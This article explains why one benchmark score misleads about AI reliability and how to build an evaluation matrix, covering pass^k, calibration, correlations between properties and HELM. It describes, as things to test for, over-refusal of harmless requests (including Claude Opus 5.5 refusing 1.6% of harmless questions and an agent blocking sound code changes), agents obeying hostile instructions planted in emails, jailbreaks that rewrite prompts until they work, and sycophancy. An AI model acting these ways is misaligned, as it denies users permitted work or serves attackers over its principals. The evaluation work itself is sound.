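# Why one benchmark score misleads about AI reliability, and how to build an evaluation matrix

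## What one benchmark score reports and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, buyers and regulators use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models, especially large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to requests. Some of these models work as agents, which call tools such as a web browser or a database, receive the results and take further steps until they finish the task. A benchmark score is usually a single number, the percentage of tasks on which the model succeeded.

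A benchmark score mainly measures capability, meaning what a model can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Reliability is how far people can depend on the model to give the same result when a task is repeated, keep performing well when conditions change, and fail only in known and bounded ways. A company that lets a model issue refunds needs to know about both. An evaluation matrix shows both in a table, with models as rows and separately measured properties as columns.

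### How a score comes about

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) treats a benchmark as a pipeline of five stages: the dataset, the prompt, the model's generation of an answer, the extraction and grading of that answer, and the averaging. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) illustrates all five. Its dataset has 544 questions of a kind most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model received only the question, without standing instructions or tools, and made six runs (attempts, also called rollouts or trials) at each one. A second language model marked each final answer correct or incorrect against a reference answer. A question answered correctly in *c* of the six runs scores *c*/6, and the headline figure is the mean over all 544 questions.

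Automatic grading of this sort is now common, but it makes mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance to check such grades against human judgement on a representative sample. Kelly and colleagues had a model from another company review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged 3% of them as possibly right.

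Any stage of an evaluation can change the score while the model stays the same. One of the larger shifts that Berriche and colleagues found in eight cybersecurity benchmarks came from a stopping rule. One benchmark's code cut off each answer at the first line break, but Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its preliminary reasoning, before any answer, so the grader received empty text. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before grading, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. That fault affected only one of the ten models, but smaller effects are routine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a custom prompt from the model's developer. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which the model was tested.

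The percentage is also ambiguous. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers nearly always care about the wider population, where accuracy is less certain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark itself without showing a significant difference across the wider population.

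### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 and never solves the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run, regardless of its earlier results. A benchmark that runs each task once will score both agents at about 80%. Running the tasks a second time reveals the difference, because none of A's results change, while about 32 of B's tasks switch between success and failure (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Running each task five times makes the difference much clearer.

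| Share of tasks on which… | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| a single run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| at least one of five runs succeeds | 80% | 99.97% |
| most of the five runs succeed | 80% | 94.2% |
| all five runs succeed | 80% | 32.8% |

B's probability of succeeding at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.2⁵, and its probability of succeeding in all five is 0.8⁵. The probability of succeeding in all *k* runs is called pass^k.

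B is the better choice wherever answers are easy to check. A programmer whose test suite rejects bad code can rerun B until the tests pass, which will almost always happen within five tries. A fails the same 20 tasks however often the programmer retries. Even without a check, taking the most common of five answers raises B's score to at least 94%, if the answers are short enough to compare.

A suits unattended work because a firm can test it on each kind of request, have its staff handle the kinds that A fails, and leave the rest to the agent. The firm cannot divide the work this way with B, because every request has a one-in-five chance of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between agents at 60% accuracy. Its example of the second kind is an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and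 denies the identical request on two others. Customers in the same position would get different answers, and the airline could be legally liable.

A's advantage depends on whether someone can tell beforehand which tasks it will fail. If those 20 tasks have no visible feature in common, such as a topic or format, a user with a new request faces the same one-in-five chance of failure as with B.

Real models fall at different points between these extremes. NIST describes two sets of problems on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more from question to question, which is closer to A. On problems about whether a logical argument is valid, they varied less between questions and more across repeated attempts at the same question, which is closer to B.

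Individual models differ in this way too. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to more than twenty models in several equivalent wordings. They compared the 118 pairs of models whose average success rates differed by at most two points. In 53% of those pairs, one model was ahead when success on one of five wordings was enough, and the other was ahead when all five had to succeed. Most of these reversals were small, and only 11 pairs had gaps of more than two points in both directions. The largest reversal was between two small, older models, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 behind when one was enough.

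### Other properties outside the average

A benchmark normally measures only clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs. Besides repeatability, its average then leaves out adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on adversarial inputs, those that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model fail. For an agent, the alteration is often in material it reads while working. CAISI, for example, planted hostile instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and counted how often an agent carried out the attacker's task.

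Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use, as when a model trained on one hospital's records is used on another's. Accuracy on such inputs is called out-of-distribution robustness. Nobody chooses these differences to make the model fail, whereas an attacker searches for its weakest point, so there is no obvious reason why a model that handles one should handle the other.

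Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a group of answers, about 80% of them are right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that lets an agent block any code change when the agent is more than 85% confident that it contains a bug. The team later discovers that the agent's 90%-confidence warnings are correct only 55% of the time, after the agent has held up dozens of sound changes. Clean accuracy cannot reveal this problem because it doesn't measure confidence. It also counts all failures equally, whether the model formats a reply badly or deletes a database.

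Distillation is a training method in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Developers use it because the student is cheaper to run. A student may come close to its teacher's clean accuracy, but the benchmark score does not show whether it also acquires the teacher's calibration or resistance to attack.

### The argument for several metrics, and the best reply to it

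The case for measuring more than the average is short enough to set out in full:

1. People who use a model need particular properties from it, such as repeatability, resistance to attack or honest confidence. Which ones they need depends on the use.
2. The average success rate does not determine these properties, since two models can share an average and differ in any of them.
3. Therefore, people who need these properties must measure them separately.

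The two agents above show that an average does not determine repeatability. How much any of this matters depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, notes that 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person reviews the work but inadequate when the agent acts alone.

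However, the argument holds only if the average also fails to predict the other properties closely enough for the decision at hand. One property can help predict another without determining it. For example, a shop assistant can make a decent guess at a person's shoe size from their height.

That assumption can be challenged, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks ranked the models in broadly similar ways. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. If the same held for reliability, a buyer could rely on one score and save the cost of the other tests.

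Zhu's benchmarks measure capability, though, so the result helps show whether a model that is good at coding is also good at science, but not whether it resists attack. Faghih and colleagues offer more direct support for the reply. Across all their models, ranking by ordinary accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking by the share of questions a model answered correctly in every wording. The two rankings agreed less for models with similar accuracy, which are the ones a buyer usually chooses between. In 40 of 164 pairs with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model answered a smaller share of questions correctly in every wording, although the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

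Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, so the problem should disappear as models approach that limit, but they answer that current models are far from it on realistic agent tasks. Even near-perfect accuracy may not be enough. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96–98% of the easy questions correctly on a single run, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer four closely related questions correctly, four times each.

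Only testing can therefore show whether one score is a good enough proxy, and the answer may differ between properties. Evidence on repeated runs, attacks, unfamiliar inputs and distilled models is relevant.

### The parts of an evaluation matrix

A small matrix, before anyone has filled it in, might look like this:

| Model and settings | Clean accuracy | All five runs succeed | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on shifted inputs | Calibration error |
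|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | | | | | |
| Model B | | | | | |
| Student distilled from A | | | | | |
| *Test conditions* | *tasks, prompt, grader* | *same tasks, settings for repeats* | *type of attack, tries allowed* | *source of the new inputs* | *how the model states its confidence* |

Each row is one model in one configuration, because the version, the amount of reasoning, the tools and the safeguards can all change the results. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the capabilities of several American models with their system-level safeguards off, to see the most the models could do. It ran its security tests with those safeguards on, to test the models as the public would use them. Each choice suits its purpose, but the two sets of results belong in separate rows because they come from different configurations.

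Each column holds one property, measured in one way, and its heading should show whether higher or lower scores are better. For example, higher is better for accuracy under attack, but many security tests instead report the attack's success rate, where lower is better.

A cell contains a result, its uncertainty, and the number of tasks and runs behind it. CAISI reports scores of 41.7 ± 4.5 for GLM-5.2 and 43.8 ± 5.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. The gap of about two points is smaller than either margin, so there is no good reason here to rank one model above the other, though a reader who saw only the scores would probably do so.

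The test conditions are whatever another evaluator would have to reproduce to get the same score. CAISI reports that it ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers at the maximum reasoning setting, and warns that tests through the developer's service might give different results.

A cell with no measurement should stay visibly empty. CAISI enters "N/A" for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one cybersecurity benchmark and marks the model's score on another as an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

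## Choosing what to measure

Every column in an evaluation matrix costs money to fill, and nobody could run all the benchmarks that exist. Most of them measure capability, so a matrix built from whatever is available will largely repeat clean accuracy. It is safer to work from the decision towards the test, in five steps:

1. Name the decision and the deployment: what the model will do, for whom, with which tools, and who checks its work.
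2. List the failures that would matter there.
3. Turn each failure into a property that a number can describe.
4. Find or build a test that measures the property.
5. Drop any column that adds nothing to the others.

Consider a retailer choosing between three models for an agent that answers customers and pays refunds of up to $200 without human approval. Its list might begin like this:

| Failure | Property | What the test has to do |
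|---|---|---|
| Two customers with the same claim get different answers | Repeatability | Run each request several times |
| A customer's email hides an instruction to pay out | Adversarial robustness | Plant hostile instructions in messages the agent reads |
| The agent mishandles slang or a new product line | Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness | Use kinds of request the agent has not met |
| The agent guesses when it should pass the case to a person | Calibration | Record the agent's confidence and compare it with the results |
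| The agent turns away harmless requests | Over-refusal | Use harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones |
| The agent refunds the wrong amount | Compliance with rules | Check every action against written limits |

If an employee approved every payment, the retailer could spend less on testing for hidden instructions and wrong amounts. A failure with no suitable test still gets a column, which is left empty so that nobody assumes the risk is absent.

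A checklist helps evaluators consider kinds of failure that have not happened yet. Princeton University's comment to NIST provides one drawn from aviation, nuclear power, car safety and industrial process control. It divides reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (gradual rather than sudden decline when conditions change), predictability (the agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). The comment recommends that NIST make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability. It also lists what a benchmark must allow to measure these qualities: repeated runs of the same task, controlled changes to prompts and environments, a way to extract the agent's confidence, and explicit rules that the agent can break. A benchmark with none of these features can fill only the accuracy column of the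 evaluation matrix.

Princeton University describes the four dimensions as independent of raw capability. That is true of the definitions, since a weak model can be dependable on the tasks it handles. The number of columns left after the fifth step depends on how strongly scores on real tests correlate.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test called "reasoning" or "robustness" may measure something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is good evidence about the property the test is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

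*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) checked how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

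These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Still, the gaps are too large for a buyer to assume that a published benchmark measures what its name suggests.

A buyer can read the tasks to see whether they require a skill that the test isn't meant to measure. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is supposed to test reasoning, but a model can also fail it through poor reading or arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression that the grader then evaluates, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

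The choice of benchmark also depends on whether its tasks represent the work the model will do. Many tasks come from sources that were easy to obtain. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators and uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers.

Faulty answer keys are a third problem, and they distort some columns more than others. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. An agent that solves a task with high confidence but is marked wrong looks overconfident. When they removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

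The remaining check needs data from many models. A test's scores should correlate with those from other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and should not correlate much with those from tests of different properties (discriminant validity). A "safety" test that ranks models in the same order as a mathematics test lacks discriminant validity, even if its questions look sensible.

### HELM, an early large matrix

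In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) built the first matrix large enough for such comparisons. They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on scenarios, each of which combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about anatomy in English. For 16 core scenarios, they set out to measure seven things: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed 98 of the 112 combinations. They also added 26 narrower scenarios on matters such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

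Two features of HELM's design are worth imitating. It measured different properties on the same tasks wherever it could, so differences between those columns could not come from the subject matter. It also gave nearly every model the same tests. Earlier work had evaluated the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96.0%.

In HELM, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated in every scenario. Liang and colleagues thought this was partly because they scored robustness as a model's worst result across small changes to the input, such as typing errors. The correlation also had large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers altered the inputs.

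Calibration, by contrast, was related to accuracy in opposite ways on two multiple-choice tests of common sense. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were usually better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, they were usually worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. A buyer who measured calibration on only one test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, so a calibration column needs tasks close to the intended use.

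Even when the researchers tested every model under identical conditions, the way they presented and scored the answer options could change which model did better. When they scored each OpenBookQA option separately, correcting for how likely the option was on its own, Meta's OPT got 58.6% and an Anthropic model got 55.8%. When they put all the options in a single prompt, OPT got 30.9% and the Anthropic model got 69.6%.

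Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs HELM, expanded it into a family of leaderboards. The project's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists work on medicine, finance, images and audio. CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) was one of the later additions. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026. The code and existing results remain online, and volunteers maintain them when they have time. HELM is still useful as a template, but anyone comparing newer models has to run the tests themselves and check that the old scenarios still work.

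### Testing whether a column adds anything

Once a draft matrix has scores for many models, its builder can calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Two columns with a correlation near 1 are close to duplicates, at least for those models. A correlation near 0 means that one column barely helps predict the other, and a negative correlation means that models strong in one tend to be weak in the other.

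A high correlation has two possible explanations. The tests may measure the same property, or both scores may rise with general capability, because larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything. To tell these apart, the builder needs an estimate of general capability. The usual method is principal component analysis:

1. Take a table of models against capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have the same mean and spread.
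2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. This is the first principal component.
3. Use each model's value on that sum as its capability score.
4. Correlate every other column of the matrix with the capability score.

The builder can then calculate how far two columns, *a* and *b*, still agree among models of equal capability, *g*. This is the partial correlation:

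(r_ab − r_ag × r_bg) / √[(1 − r_ag²)(1 − r_bg²)]

Suppose scores on two tests correlate at 0.75. If each test correlates at 0.85 with capability, their partial correlation after controlling for capability is only 0.10, so capability accounts for nearly all of the agreement. If each correlates at 0.5 with capability, the partial correlation is 0.67, so the tests share something besides capability and one might replace the other.

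A column is a candidate for removal if little variation in its scores remains after subtracting what each model's capability predicts. The remaining variation could also be noise, and rerunning the test with fresh questions can check for this. If the models that scored better than predicted do so again, the column contains real information.

### The case for a single score

For ordinary benchmarks, general capability explains most of the differences between models. Zhu found that one dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation, and other studies have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90.0% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. An earlier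 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Zhu summarises, covered 591 models and 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73.

Models' scores on many tests labelled "safety" correlate with the same dimension. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the procedure above to calculate capability scores for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety tests. They rescaled the safety tests so that a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

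| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a model | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint from harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
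| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are two more capability tests. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

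There is therefore a serious case for relying on one score. Capability predicts the results of many tests meant to measure something else, and an average over several capability benchmarks is less noisy than any single specialised test. A buyer with a small budget might learn more from one good capability score than from a matrix with ten poorly chosen columns.

However, the size of the general factor depends on which models and tests the analysis includes. A sample that ranges from tiny to very large models will produce a strong factor, because the large models score higher on almost every test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a proxy for model size. When he built size into the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted results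 on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that relates scores to scale. Zhu also cites a 2026 study that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

A large general factor can also hide weak correlations between particular tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. That figure may rest on as few as five models, so it is only weak evidence.

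The table from *Safetywashing* contains the best evidence against relying on a single score. The correlation of −0.67 means that the more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a buyer who chose the model with the highest capability score would tend to get a more sycophantic one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the pattern.

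Calibration results can also depend on the formula used. Ren and colleagues applied two measures to the same general-knowledge questions. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each predicted probability and the actual outcome, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A model's Brier score also improves when the model is right more often, so comparing models by Brier score mostly repeats the accuracy comparison. A matrix that already has an accuracy column should use the measure of calibration error alone.

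### Correlations between nine properties

The largest test of whether reliability and safety properties are correlated is *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026). It ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine properties: adversarial robustness, OOD robustness, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), code security, hallucination, fairness, privacy, safety alignment (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal. Higher scores are better for every property, so a high over-refusal score means that the model seldom refuses harmless requests.

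| Pair of properties | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness and OOD robustness | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Hallucination and code security | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Over-refusal and safety alignment | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Over-refusal and jailbreak robustness | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |
| Privacy and each other property (average size) | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

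If capability determined everything, all of these correlations would be high and positive. The first two are, which fits the argument for a single score. The negative ones show that models that resist jailbreaks tend to refuse more harmless requests. Averaging the two properties would hide this trade-off, because a gain in one could cancel a loss in the other. The trade-off is only a tendency, though. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation, and GPT-5 mini (labelled GPT-5 in the study) did well on both, scoring 90.2 for jailbreak robustness and 87.9 for over-refusal.

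Privacy scores have little connection with most of the other scores. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest jailbreak score of any model, 99.5, but scored only 48.4 for privacy, while GPT-4o scored 51.4 for jailbreaks and 91.1 for privacy. Deniz and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training does not ensure privacy.

That may be right, but a low correlation can also come from a poor test. The privacy score averages four quite different measurements of whether a model reproduces email addresses from a public archive, reproduces personal details from court records, declines to reveal personal information, and agrees with people's judgements about privacy. This average might correlate weakly with everything even if its parts did not. Random error also lowers correlations. If two properties truly correlate at 0.8, but each test correlates at only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, the expected correlation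 between their test scores is 0.4. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good.

High correlations need the same scrutiny. The OOD score comes from one test, in which the model classifies the sentiment of sentences altered with styles such as Shakespearean or biblical English and errors such as typos. The adversarial score comes from two tests of altered sentences, which also include sentiment classification. Some of the 0.75 correlation may therefore reflect skill at classifying short texts. Neither score covers hostile instructions hidden in an email, so the retailer could not use either for the second row of its list.

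One heading may also cover several properties. The study's jailbreak score averages three kinds of attack. Grok 4 Fast scored 96.8 against a set of fixed jailbreak prompts and 99.7 against requests written in code, but 23.0 when another model kept rewriting the prompt until it worked. Its average of 73.2 is far from all three scores. When scores within a column differ this much, evaluators should split the column.

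### What a correlation shows about one model

A correlation of 0.75 between two robustness scores means that one accounts for about 56% of the variation in the other across the models tested. That is useful for deciding which tests to run first and for spotting surprising results to recheck. It is much less useful for filling in a missing cell, because knowing one score reduces the typical error in guessing the other by only about a third. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 23% of randomly chosen pairs of models will rank in opposite orders on the two columns.

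In the aiXamine results, Llama 3.2-3B beats Gemma 3-4B on out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness by 86.2 to 83.2, but loses on adversarial robustness by 43.9 to 62.1. A buyer who ran only the OOD test would have picked the model that scored 18 points lower on adversarial robustness.

The risk is greater among the models a buyer is likely to consider. For the study's 20 highest-ranked models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.52 between the two kinds of robustness, compared with 0.75 for the full sample. Some decline is normal when a sample covers a narrower range, but at 0.52 about a third of model pairs would rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of robustness. The full sample may also contain less evidence than its size suggests because many of its models are closely related, including seven sizes of Qwen3.5.

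A correlation also doesn't show what will happen when somebody changes a model. The two kinds of robustness may have risen together because scale and better data improved both. A different change, such as fine-tuning, compression or a new safety filter, could affect only one. Deniz and colleagues report that one form of distillation nearly eliminated a model's adversarial robustness, which nobody could have inferred from the original model's scores, so a changed model needs new measurements in every column that matters.

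The fifth step therefore depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, as well as on the correlation. The retailer can drop a second general-knowledge benchmark that ranks its candidates in the same order as the first, since an occasional exception would do little harm. It should keep separate columns for hostile instructions and unfamiliar requests even if they correlate at 0.75, because one exception could be a model that pays refunds to anyone who knows how to trick it.

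## Measuring whether a model is right every time

The first failure on the retailer's list was that two customers with the same claim might get different answers. Testing for this needs no new tasks, only several runs of each existing one. For each task the evaluator then has two numbers: *n*, the runs made, and *c*, the runs that succeeded. Two measures turn these counts into probabilities:

- **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
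- **pass^k**, the chance that all *k* runs succeed: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. So C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of *k* runs, C(c, k) is the number of sets with only successes, and C(n − c, k) is the number with only failures. When *k* is 1, both measures equal c/n, which is pass@1. A benchmark reports the average over its tasks.

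Suppose a model succeeds in five of six runs and *k* is 4. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six, and five of them leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or about 33%. The model's pass@4 is 100%, because every set of four includes at least one success.

The formula for pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It suits programming, where failed attempts are easy to reject. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent usually gets one chance with each customer. In this benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has database tools and a written policy. A run succeeds if the final database matches the only outcome the policy allows and the agent has told the customer everything they needed to know. The simulated customer words its messages differently each time,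 so repeated runs also test whether the agent copes with small changes in a conversation. GPT-4o, the best performer in 2024, succeeded in 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

### Mistakes in calculating pass^k

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives an estimate that is too high on average, because it in effect counts the same successful run more than once. For five successes in six runs, this method gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, while the counting formula gives 33%. If a model's true success rate on a task is 80%, its chance of four successes in four runs is 41.0%. Over many six-run evaluations of that model, the counting formula averages 41.0% and the power method averages 50.6%.

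Some published results use the shortcut anyway. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, applies it to 20 runs with *k* set to 20. A task with 19 successes then adds 36% to the total, but would add nothing under the counting formula. A matrix should therefore state which formula it uses.

Evaluators also need to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising GPT-4o's 61% average to the eighth power gives 2%, but its actual pass^8 was more than ten times higher because it solved some tasks nearly every time.

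Neither measure predicts future runs unless the runs are independent and the model's configuration stays fixed, as *Bank-World* (2026) notes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains that runs may not be independent if, for example, they share a prompt template or use data left over from earlier runs. If a service succeeds 90% of the time on good days and 70% on bad days, an evaluator who tested only on good days would expect four successes in a row 66% of the time, but a user on a bad day would get them only 24% of the time. Spreading the runs over several days reduces this risk.

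### Families of related prompts

Real users rarely repeat a request word for word. Kelly and colleagues therefore grouped the prompts of Humanity's First Exam into families of four that call for the same skill, and extended both measures to the family:

- **family pass^k** = the product of the four prompts' pass^k
- **family pass@k** = 1 − the product of the four values of (1 − pass@k)

If a model runs four times on each of the four prompts in a family, family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 runs succeed, and family pass@4 is the chance that at least one does.

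Suppose a model attempts each of four related prompts six times and gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 correct. Its average accuracy is 95.8% (23 of 24 runs). The first three prompts have a pass^4 of 1 and the last has a pass^4 of 1/3, so the single failed run lowers the family's pass^4 from 1 to 1/3.

| Correct runs out of six | Average accuracy | Family pass^4 | Family pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
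| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8% | 33.3% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 91.7% | 11.1% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 91.7% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, a model that always fails one of the four prompts still gets full marks on family pass@4.

### How the researchers built Humanity's First Exam

Social media posts showing new models failing at basic tasks inspired the exam. Kelly and colleagues used a pilot set of 500 prompts to identify 23 simple skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list or seeing where an arrow points. They then wrote 321 new "seed" prompts. Each prompt had to test one skill, be easy to explain, require no expertise, and make a failure look absurd. At least one of five existing models had to fail each prompt at least once in four runs.

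Next, they wrote four variants of each seed by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of an image. The answer could change, but the skill tested and the difficulty had to stay the same. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it, and finished with 315 families of five prompts each.

Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper, without calculators or web searches, and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed, and another 115 because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. They dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four prompts per family and 544 in total, of which 316 include an image. The number of skills covered fell from 23 to 20.

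On the seeds the researchers kept, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. This human baseline is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the same answers to choose the seeds, which pushes the figure up, and because nobody attempted the variants or answered a question twice. Twelve of the models beat 90.8% on single runs. People's score on family pass^4 is unknown and could easily be lower than the best models' scores, since people also make careless mistakes.

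### Results for 18 models

Kelly and colleagues made six runs per prompt with each of 18 models. These eight show the range, each at its highest tested reasoning setting:

| Model | Single run (pass@1) | Same prompt four times (pass^4) | Whole family (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
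| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% ± 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% ± 6.0 |

Some failures were refusals or unfinished answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. If its refusals and its few unfinished answers had counted as correct, its family score would have been 67.4%.

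About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, although only 58% of the prompts contain one. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, though a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. People showed the opposite pattern on the original 315 seeds, doing best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones.

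More reasoning helped mainly with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The benefit also varied between models. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8%, about the same as at its highest setting. A buyer who plans to save money by using low effort would therefore rank Neon above Astra, the reverse of their order at higher effort.

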